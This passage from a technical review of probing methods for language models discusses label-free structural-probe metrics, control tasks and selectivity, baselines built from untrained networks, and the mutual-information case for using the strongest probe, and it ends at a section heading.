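Li and colleagues intend the method to cover other properties too. A researcher would write down the conditions that every valid labelling must meet, then measure how far the probe's output is from meeting them. Li and colleagues argue that any feature useful for interpretation has such internal constraints. Grammatical number looks like a counterexample, because the nouns in a list can be singular or plural in any combination. Every labelling is therefore valid, and any confident probe would get a perfect score.

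### Three metrics and an inequality

For a sentence of n words with predicted depths p, the error relative to a sequence x is

E(p, x) = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)².

Li and colleagues define three metrics from this error. For each of them, they average E over all sentences and choose the matrix B that makes the average as small as possible. The metrics differ only in the sequence x:

- X_sp uses the annotated depths, so it is the structural probe's error, with squared differences.
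- X_ssp uses the valid sequence closest to the predictions.
- X_essp uses the valid sequence farthest from the predictions.

The three are always in the same order:

X_ssp ≤ X_sp ≤ X_essp.

The inequality holds because the annotated depths are one of the valid sequences. For any matrix and sentence, the error relative to them therefore lies between the smallest and largest errors over all valid sequences, and averaging over sentences preserves this order. With the matrix that is best for the annotated depths, the average error relative to the closest sequences is thus at most X_sp, and choosing the best matrix for the closest sequences instead cannot increase this error. The other half of the inequality follows in the same way from the matrix that is best for the farthest sequences.

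In principle, then, a researcher could find upper and lower limits for the structural probe's error without any annotated trees, but these limits are difficult to compute.

### Finding the closest sequence

Suppose the predicted depths are 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.5. The closest valid sequence keeps the words in order of predicted depth, since swapping two depths that are out of order never increases the error. The sequence starts with 1 and 2, and each later depth is either the same as the one before it or 1 greater, so there are eight sequences to check for five words and about 268 million for 30.

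Li and colleagues therefore use a greedy rule. It starts with depths 1 and 2, then goes through the predictions in ascending order, raising the depth by 1 whenever the higher value is at least as close to the prediction as the current one.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted depth | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | |
| Closest valid sequence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.94 |
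| Greedy rule | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.74 |

The greedy rule goes wrong at the fourth word. The prediction 2.4 is closer to 2 than to 3, so the rule stays at 2 and saves 0.20 in squared error. It can then reach only 3 at the fifth word, where the squared error is 2.25 instead of the 0.25 possible if it had moved to 3 at the fourth word.

Li and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the greedy rule gives the smallest possible error if neighbouring predictions in sorted order are at most 1 apart. The rule then never needs to increase the depth by two levels at once, and the depth it gives each word is at least as close to the prediction as the depth in any other valid sequence with the same order. The example breaks this condition because 2.4 and 4.5 are 2.1 apart. Li and colleagues expect such gaps to be rare unless the vectors encode trees badly. If they are right, the approximation is least accurate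 for layers that should score poorly anyway.

The approximation isn't necessary, because dynamic programming, a standard technique, can find the exact answer in about n²/2 steps, or 450 for a sentence of 30 words. A program goes through the sorted predictions and records, for each depth the current word could have, the lowest total error of any sequence that ends at that depth. Li and colleagues mention only exhaustive enumeration as an alternative to the approximation.

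### The upper bound is too low

Li and colleagues found no comparable rule for the farthest sequence, so they rearrange the depths from the greedy rule. In the example, those depths are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and their worst arrangement has a total squared error of 17.54. The farthest valid sequence is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, with an error of 37.74. Any rearrangement of the greedy depths is a valid sequence, so this method can underestimate the maximum error but never overestimate it.

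A short calculation, which is not in the paper by Li and colleagues, gives a lower bound on the true X_essp. In a ten-word sentence, the depths 1 to 10 are valid in any order. Averaged over these orders, the squared error for each word is at least 8.25 (the variance of the numbers 1 to 10), whatever the probe predicts. The worst order is at least as bad as the average, so the true X_essp for ten-word sentences is at least 8.25 for every model and layer. For n words the lower bound is (n² − 1)/12, which is 0.67 for three words. Li and colleagues report values as low as 0.345, so their figures can't be the upper bound that the inequality describes.

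### What they measured in BERT-large

Li and colleagues trained the probes on 47,136 sentences from four standard language-understanding datasets. Their main results include whole words, BERT's word pieces and the special markers it adds to a sentence. The table shows some of the 25 sets of vectors they tested, which run from the input layer (layer 0) to layer 24. Lower values are better, and the last column is the average of X_ssp and X_essp.

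| Layer | X_ssp | X_sp | X_essp, approximated | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.308 | 5.382 | 2.711 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 0.536 | 0.277 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.170 | 0.351 | 0.192 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.142 | 0.347 | 0.179 |
| 12 | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.391 | 0.223 |
| 15 | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.525 | 0.307 |
| 16 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.663 | 0.377 |
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.162 | 1.045 | 0.569 |
| 24 | 0.113 | 0.328 | 1.837 | 0.975 |

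X_ssp is between 0.01 and 0.05 for layers 0 to 11, between 0.05 and 0.1 for layers 12 to 21, and slightly above 0.1 for the last three. X_essp is between 0.3 and 0.4 for layers 3, 4 and 7 to 12, and rises above 1 from layer 20. Li and colleagues name layer 8 as the best on both metrics, although layer 7 has a slightly lower X_essp, at 0.345. They name layer 16 as the best on X_sp, but layer 15 is the best in their own figures. Layers 15 and 16 are also the two BERT-large layers that did best in Hewitt and Manning's experiments.

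Li and colleagues speculate from these curves that BERT works in stages. On this account, the layers up to about the eighth encode tree structure in general, the next ones adapt to the trees of real sentences at some cost to the general structure, and the layers after the sixteenth gradually lose both. Their results for RoBERTa-large, a similar model, don't fit this well. Excluding the input layer, RoBERTa-large has its best X_sp at layer 9 and its best X_ssp at layer 12, so the adaptation to real trees would peak before the general structure does.

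The figures also violate the inequality. X_sp is below X_ssp, which should be its lower bound, at layers 14 to 17 of BERT-large and at 12 of the 25 layers of RoBERTa-large. Li and colleagues attribute this to their approximations and perhaps to fluctuations in training. The inequality is a theorem, so if both metrics refer to the same sentences and tokens, the exact X_ssp at layer 15 can't exceed 0.062 and the reported 0.088 is at least 40% too high. The dip in X_ssp around layer 8 may therefore come partly from the greedy rule or the training.

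### The midpoint estimate

Li and colleagues estimate X_sp without labels by averaging X_ssp and X_essp. For each sentence, they place the annotated depths' error on a scale from 0, the smallest possible error, to 1, the largest. They conjecture that, for a model with no particular bias, this position follows a symmetric distribution with density 6(x − x²) and mean one half.

Even if the position were exactly one half for every sentence and every matrix, the midpoint might not equal X_sp. Each metric has its own best matrix, and the matrix that brings predictions closest to some tree may not be the one that best limits the worst case. X_sp would require the same matrix for both, so it would be at least as large as the midpoint. In the BERT-large results, however, X_sp is smaller than the midpoint at 24 of the 25 layers, so the annotated depths usually fall in the lower half of the range,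 as we would expect from a probe trained on those depths.

Li and colleagues say that X_sp is very close to the midpoint in layers 1 to 6, and infer that these layers may not capture how real syntax trees are distributed. The match is good for layers 1 to 4, but the midpoint is about 70% too high at layers 5 and 6 and five times too high at layer 15. Using the true X_essp instead of the approximation would make the match worse, because every midpoint for ten-word sentences would then be above 4.

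### Using the metric in training

A metric that needs no labels can serve as a training signal on any text. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT-large on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. They added a penalty proportional to the X_ssp of one chosen layer, scaled to about a tenth of the task loss. If better tree structure in that layer helps with the task, the score should rise. The scores, from ten random seeds, are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100, where 0 is no better than chance.

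| Layer with the penalty | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.34 | 1.71 | 66.54 |
| 3 | 63.90 | 2.66 | 68.73 |
| 5 | 63.90 | 1.36 | 66.04 |
| 10 | 64.87 | 2.07 | 68.47 |
| 12 to 19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 5.48 | 16.46 | 54.87 |
| 24 | 40.43 | 26.60 | 62.52 |

Li and colleagues predicted that a layer near the eighth would benefit most and that layers 14 to 18 would be unsuitable, and the results agree with both predictions. But the gain at layer 10 is only 1.53 points, with a standard error of about 0.9, and layer 10 is the best of several layers they tried, so chance could easily explain the gain.

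The failures are much clearer, but hard to interpret. A correlation of exactly zero in every run suggests that the model gave the same answer to every sentence. At layer 20, the mean, standard deviation and best run together imply that one run worked and the other nine scored zero. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers already have the lowest X_ssp that is useful to the model. But the penalty may have made training unstable for reasons unrelated to trees. They could have tested this by applying an equally large penalty unrelated to tree structure.

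### Good scores without syntax

The most serious problem with X_ssp is that vectors can satisfy the constraints without containing any syntax. For example, the depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in word order are valid for every five-word sentence, whatever its real tree, because they are the depths of a chain in which each word depends on the one before it. X_ssp is therefore zero if the vectors encode each word's position and a matrix B can turn that position into squared length.

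The chain predicts annotated depths poorly. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, its average rank correlation with them was 0.27, compared with 0.88 for layer 15 of BERT-large and 0.89 for layer 16. The label-based score thus separates position from syntax in a case where both get a perfect X_ssp score.

Other shortcuts need even less information. A probe that predicts a depth of 2 for every token has an error of 1/n, because the closest valid sequence changes just one depth to 1. That is 0.10 for ten tokens and 0.05 for twenty. Layers 12 to 24 of BERT-large have errors between 0.054 and 0.113, about what this probe would get on sentences of ordinary length. The probe can produce this output whenever some matrix makes all the vectors roughly equal in length. It can do even better by using BERT's opening marker, which has the same vector in every sentence at the input layer. A matrix that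 gives the marker a squared length of 1 and everything else a squared length of 2 would have zero error, because the probe would treat the marker as the root.

Li and colleagues' results don't show which of these shortcuts, if any, their trained probes used. But the input layer's scores make some shortcut likely. Its vectors represent a token and its position but nothing about the other words, so they can't contain the sentence's tree. Yet its X_ssp of 0.039 is in the best band, ahead of every layer from 12 onwards. In RoBERTa-large, the input layer has the best X_ssp, at 0.008, and no other layer gets below 0.110. X_ssp therefore fails the usual check on a syntax probe, because it gives RoBERTa-large's static vectors a better score than its contextual ones. Li and colleagues rely on X_essp to distinguish the input layer from the others, but the X_essp they report is not the quantity they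 defined.

A reviewer of *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* raised a related objection to that paper's parser, which can output only trees. The reviewer argued that building in this constraint prevents an experiment from showing whether the probe found trees "organically". The paper's reply was that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only in the form of distances. This reply works for probes trained with labels, because their output for a new sentence can still be the wrong tree. It does not work for X_ssp, where any valid tree counts as correct.

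### Controls for word order

Annotated trees don't fully remove the influence of position. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) used labels to train structural probes on BERT-large and two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Llama 2. The probes were more likely to link words that stood close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4. At a depth of 10, the probes did no better than distances between the untransformed vectors. On ordinary text, they still recovered links far more accurately than a baseline that used word order alone. Labels made it possible to measure both the bias and the accuracy that remained despite it.

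de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, ran the kind of check that X_ssp lacks. They applied the structural probe to models trained on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, and compared the results for real dependency trees with those for chains that link each word to its neighbours. They concluded that the scores reflected some syntax as well as word order. They also probed a model that had trained only on sounds other than speech. One of their speech models overtook it on most linguistic properties after about 10,000 training steps, but on dependency trees only after about 50,000. Without that comparison, the earlier scores could have passed for knowledge of Dutch syntax.

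*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) builds trees without labels or a trained matrix. It links each token to the earlier token with the closest vector, which always produces a tree, and then examines the tree's shape. One measure is the share of connected four-token fragments whose tokens are consecutive in the sentence. For a seven-token sentence, a chain linking each token to the one before it scores 1, while a tree linking every other token directly to the first scores 1/20. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rises up to the middle layers and then falls.

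The chain gets the highest possible score here too, but Sakajo and colleagues claim only to measure how much neighbouring tokens stay together, and they don't equate their trees with syntax. When they repeated the measurement on shuffled text, the share fell, and it fell further when they shuffled smaller units. The pattern therefore depends on natural word order and doesn't come only from the way they build trees. The same test would suit X_ssp, because if its value stayed the same on shuffled sentences, it could hardly be measuring grammar.

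## Selectivity and whether the probe learned the task itself

Annotated labels make a probe's score easier to interpret, but they also let the probe learn the task while relying little on the language model. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) gives an example. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, on language modelling, translation and two other tasks. They then trained MLP probes to predict part-of-speech tags from these networks' vectors and from those of an untrained LSTM with random weights. The table compares the best layers above the word embeddings with a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

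| Share of the labelled sentences used | Most common tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the labels, a probe on an untrained network scores within about three points of a probe on the best trained one. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to memorisation. Even with random weights, the vector for a word still identifies the word and its neighbours, so a probe with enough labelled sentences can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. With 1% of the labels, there are too few combinations for memorisation to work, and the probe on the untrained network falls below the baseline.

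To test this explanation, they trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from its vector. The untrained network did better than every trained one, so the trained networks' lead in tagging can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

Probes tagged more accurately from the untrained network's first layer than from its second, as they did with most of the trained networks. A difference between layers may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training.

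### Untrained networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.) The researcher trains the same probe on B randomly initialised copies of the network and counts the number k that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

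p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies of BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat probes on the random copies. On part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers did. Layers that fail this test may still contain the information. The random copies are hard to beat because even random word vectors differ from one another, so a probe can learn from the labels that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

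The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses some networks with entirely random weights and others that keep the trained word embeddings. Comparing a trained network with the first kind measures everything that training contributed, while using the second kind measures only what training added beyond the embeddings. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) keeps the transformer layers random but trains the embeddings on the probing task. The random network and the frozen pretrained one then have the same trainable parts, so any gap between them comes from the pretrained layers.

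All these baselines compare two sets of vectors using the same kind of probe. John Hewitt points out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, his informal account of work with Percy Liang, that they don't directly measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

### Control tasks

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the probe a second task that the language model could not have learned. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible labels as the real task, but its labels meet two conditions:

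- Structure: a token's label depends only on its word type, meaning the word itself regardless of context.
- Randomness: the researcher draws the label for each word type independently at random.

If C(v) is the label drawn for word type v, the correct answer for a sentence x₁, …, x_T is C(x₁), …, C(x_T). For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the 45 real tags in proportion to their frequency, so common tags stayed common. One possible draw gives these labels to "They saw the saw":

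| | They | saw | the | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | past-tense verb | determiner | singular noun |
| Control label | singular noun | determiner | adverb | determiner |

The two occurrences of "saw" have different real tags but the same control label, which "saw" keeps in every training and test sentence. A probe can learn the control task only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising the word's label. It has to guess the label of any word that was not in its training data. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most the share of test tokens whose words were in the training data, plus a small amount from correct guesses.

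Selectivity is then the real-task accuracy minus the control-task accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang built another control for dependency edges, where the probe must find the position of the word that each word depends on. The possible answers vary with sentence length, so the control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. If "saw" gets the last-word rule, the answer for both occurrences in the example is position 4.

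### Accurate probes that also memorise

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text. Their simplest probe for dependency edges was bilinear, scoring each pair of words by hᵢᵀAhⱼ, where A is a learned matrix. The MLPs in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
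|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP with an L2 penalty | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

(The paper's text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the bilinear probe without dropout, but its table of results shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

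On part-of-speech tags, the MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain on the real task may come from its greater flexibility rather than anything in ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a lot. Very common words such as "the" and "of" make up a large part of any text, so a probe can score well on the control after learning the labels of relatively few words.

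Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular way of keeping probes simple, but it didn't make the MLP more selective on tags. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorising control labels doesn't create such a gap, because the memorised labels are just as correct in the test sentences.

A hidden layer of only ten units restricts the probe more directly, because everything the probe uses has to pass through ten numbers. That is enough to tell the tags apart, but it makes storing separate labels for thousands of words much harder. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity on tags, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges.

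Hewitt and Liang found that the MLPs remained the most accurate probes for dependency edges even when tuned for selectivity. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax trees, and that an MLP is sometimes the better choice despite its lower selectivity.

### Which layer is better at grammar?

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives more accurate part-of-speech tags than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with an untrained recurrent layer placed on top of ELMo's own word vectors:

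| Vectors | Linear probe, real task | Linear probe, control task | Linear probe, selectivity | MLP, real task | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

An MLP probe predicts parts of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained layer. But the control scores show that the word is also harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must therefore rely on something else that layer encodes, such as a representation of the part of speech. The lower accuracy therefore need not mean that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

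Their argument is plausible but not conclusive. The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than the first's because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the control task and only 0.6 points lower on the real task. This shows that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, not that parts of speech are easier to read. Hewitt concedes something similar in his informal account, writing that the result only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

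### What is wrong with memorising?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that it is a "false dichotomy" to ask whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task. Their general argument is based on mutual information, but they also raise two objections specific to control tasks.

Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language. They see no reason to penalise a probe for it, since everyone who speaks English has had to memorise its words.

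A researcher who wants to learn about a language model has to separate what the model has memorised from what the probe has memorised, even though Pimentel and colleagues are right that people memorise words. If the model has learned that "dogs" is a noun, its training put that information into the vector. If the probe has stored this fact, the information came from the people who annotated the sentences, and the vector only had to identify the word.

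The separation is never complete, because every probe learns something from its labels. Even if the vectors have a clear direction for nouns, the probe has to learn from the labels which direction it is. But a single direction works for all nouns, including new ones, while a memorised list needs an entry for each noun. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the labels relies on this difference. So does testing the probe on words that don't occur in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, splits its words this way and argues that control tasks then have no purpose. The argument holds for whole words, but a part-of-speech probe could still memorise pieces of words, such as the ending "-ness".

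Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task is too artificial. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters. It returns the training label for each word seen in training and the most common label for all others. If a fraction u of the test tokens are new words, and the most common label is wrong for a fraction e of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − ue. With u = 3% and e = 85%, this is about 97.5%.

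Hewitt and Liang don't dispute that memorising solves the control task, and they describe the same upper limit on accuracy. They designed the task to measure how closely a probe can imitate a lookup table from the vectors alone. But the objection does show that zero is not a natural baseline for selectivity. According to Zhang and Bowman's figures, a table of each word's most common tag gets about 90% of the real tags right. If it gets 97.5% on the control, its selectivity is about −7, because a word can have several real tags but only one control tag. So a probe with a selectivity of zero could still be doing more than looking up words.

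The two sides also interpret the MLP's mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labelled "Systems" in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though annotators had marked it as singular. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead a researcher about what the vectors contain. Which view is more relevant depends on what the researcher wants to know. The MLP gives a better estimate of how much information is in the vectors, but it may have learned some distinctions itself that the vectors don't make.

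*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) tries to narrow the dispute with a proof that, if both use cross-entropy, selectivity has very similar error to the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which compares the vectors with versions stripped of context. The experiments are less convincing, because the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. However, switching either criterion from accuracy to cross-entropy gave correlations about as weak.

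### What low selectivity shows

Low selectivity shows that the probe can read word identity from the vectors and attach arbitrary labels to it, but not that the probe solved the real task this way. Suppose one part of each vector encodes the word's part of speech and another part encodes the word itself. A linear probe could then get every real tag right, along with the control label of every word it had seen in training. Its selectivity would be close to zero even though the part of speech was very easy to find in the vectors.

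Low selectivity may also reflect the vectors more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared ordinary probes with a method that extracts labels by prompting a language model. All of them did much worse on the control task when the model's weights were random, so the control score doesn't measure only the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer instead made the control task easier, perhaps because it preserved ELMo's trained word vectors. Comparing the selectivity of two probes is therefore safest when both use the same vectors.

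*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a case where selectivity is negative but still informative. It used linear probes to predict a word's depth in the dependency tree and the length of its dependency link at different stages of two models' training. Selectivity was negative at every stage, because word identity is easy to read from the vectors while depth and length depend on context. But selectivity rose steadily during training, almost entirely because scores on the real tasks improved while the control scores hardly changed.

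The same paper shows that selectivity can exceed the score on the real task. For properties of short word sequences, the paper measures R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, which is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the average. No sequence occurred in both the training and test data, so memorising control values did not help, and the control R² was negative. Because selectivity is the real score minus the control score, a probe with an R² of 0.5 on the real task and −0.1 on the control would have a selectivity of 0.6, but the extra 0.1 does not measure anything about the language model.

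### Controls for chains of thought

Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. In research on current language models, the feature that a probe might exploit is often something other than the word, such as position, which was the concern of Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

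They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks and had the models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought). They also ran each question with an instruction to answer directly. They copied the vector of one reasoning token into the direct run, replacing the vector at the end of the prompt. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the copied vector "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone. On questions it wasn't trained on, its average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

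Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance just by estimating a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to measure this. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions have a recovering vector at the tenth token:

- The origin control gives all 100 vectors at that position the same random label. The researchers draw the labels so that the overall share of recovering vectors stays the same.
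- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the 100 vectors. Twenty of them still count as recovering, but which twenty is random.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

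The origin control adapts Hewitt and Liang's idea, with positions in place of word types. It measures how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions. The within-position control measures how much the probe could gain from the real relationship between position and success. On average the probe could gain very little, but there are exceptions. When Llama does multi-step arithmetic, the within-position control reaches an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the real labels, so position could account for much of the probe's performance.

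Within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but a probe can have positive selectivity even when it barely works. The weakest case is Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the probe's AUROC is 0.524 and its selectivity is 0.042. The control must therefore have scored 0.482, which is below chance.

Neither control accounts for question difficulty. If easy questions have many recovering vectors and hard ones have few, a probe could score well by detecting which questions are easy. Shuffling labels between questions destroys this pattern, so the control score would be low and the selectivity high, even if the probe could not distinguish the useful steps in a given chain from the rest. The researchers could check this by calculating the AUROC separately for each question.

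### One control, one explanation

A control of this kind keeps one way of predicting the labels and randomises everything else. If the probe does badly on the control, that method can't explain its success on the real task, but others might. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. A linear probe for plural nouns that only detects a final "s" would have high selectivity, because it would get most real labels right but only about half of the random ones.

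Hewitt and Liang's control tests whether a probe can memorise a label for each word, but not whether it can memorise combinations of words, which is how Zhang and Bowman explained their results with the untrained network. A control for that would need to assign random labels to pairs of neighbouring words.

Many recent studies use a weaker control that shuffles the labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with a three-way classification in 13 language models. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with the shuffled ones, which is about chance. This control helps catch errors in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into the training data. But it can't reveal a probe's capacity to memorise, because shuffled training labels don't help a probe predict the labels of new examples. Even an enormous MLP would score about a third.

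*Cosine Misleads* (2026) has a similar problem, although it cites Hewitt and Liang for its control. It assigns a random answer to each question, so no probe can beat chance unless the same questions appear in both the training and test data. Without that overlap, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves more structure by swapping whole label sequences between texts. Its control probes could still learn how common each label is at each position, and their scores stayed at the level this information allows.

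Other controls change the inputs instead of the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the model's vectors with counts of short letter sequences from the text, to measure how well a classifier can do without the language model. This control would expose the probe that detects a final "s", since a classifier that sees the letters could do just as well. The paper also compresses each vector to 64 numbers with a random matrix, but warns that the result is not a chance baseline because the compressed vector keeps some of the original information.

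## Mutual information and the case for the strongest probe

A researcher who chooses probes by selectivity may give up some accuracy for a probe that memorises less. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. They reach this conclusion in five steps:

1. Probing asks how much a representation tells us about a property.
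2. The natural measure of this is the mutual information, I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).
3. Nobody can compute H(Y | h) directly, because that requires the true probability of every label given every vector. But a probe's cross-entropy is never lower than H(Y | h), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
4. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the highest lower bound, which is the one closest to the true value.
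5. Researchers should therefore use the probe that performs best, and simplicity is no virtue.

### Deriving the bound

Let p(y | h) be the true probability of label y given the vector h, and q(y | h) the probability that the probe assigns to it. For any vector and label,

−log₂ q(y | h) = −log₂ p(y | h) + log₂ [p(y | h) / q(y | h)].

Averaged over all vectors and their labels, the left side is the probe's cross-entropy and the first term on the right is H(Y | h). The last term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, so

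cross-entropy = H(Y | h) + KL(p ‖ q).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Therefore

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy,

and the bound falls short of the true value by exactly KL(p ‖ q).

In the coin-toss example, where the property is whether a and b agree, the best linear probe gives a lower bound of 0 on the mutual information, while an MLP can give one arbitrarily close to the true value of 1 bit. Both bounds are correct, but the linear probe's is useless because mutual information is never negative.

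The inequality applies to all the text that the data represent, so researchers estimate the cross-entropy on new examples, where overfitting raises it. Pimentel and colleagues' argument therefore favours whichever probe does best on new data, despite their heading "Bigger Probes are Better". With only a few thousand labelled words, that could be a small probe.

### Did the probe learn the task?

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. They rearrange the same equation:

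cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; h) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(Y) is fixed, so the cross-entropy can be low because the mutual information is high or because the divergence is low. Zhu and Rudzicz identify high mutual information with a rich representation and low divergence with a probe that has learned the task.

The equation is correct, but a low divergence can't make uninformative vectors look informative. If the mutual information is zero, the cross-entropy is at least H(Y), so the probe does no better than guessing from label frequencies. The divergence matters more when researchers compare two sets of vectors, since one set may score worse only because the probe fits it less well.

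Hewitt and Liang worried about a different problem, which mutual information can't detect. A vector that only identifies the word may have as much mutual information with part of speech as one with a clear direction for nouns, because the word almost determines the tag.

### A perfect probe measures the language

Pimentel and colleagues then show that their own definition leads to a strange result. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, according to which processing can lose information but never add any. If z is a function of h, then knowing h and z together is the same as knowing h, so

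I(Y; h) = I(Y; h, z) = I(Y; z) + I(Y; h | z) ≥ I(Y; z).

The last step holds because I(Y; h | z), the information that h adds once we know z, is never negative.

Now let s be a sentence and h the full set of vectors that the model computes from it. Since h is a function of s, I(Y; s) ≥ I(Y; h). Suppose also that different sentences always get different vectors. Then some function recovers the sentence from its vectors, and applying the inequality to that function gives I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; s). Both can hold only if

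I(Y; h) = I(Y; s).

The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. This is true of every layer that gives different sentences different vectors, even in a network with random weights. A perfect probe would give all these layers the same score, and that score would measure how well a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues say that, under their definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical", because we already know the answer.

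### Do different sentences get different vectors?

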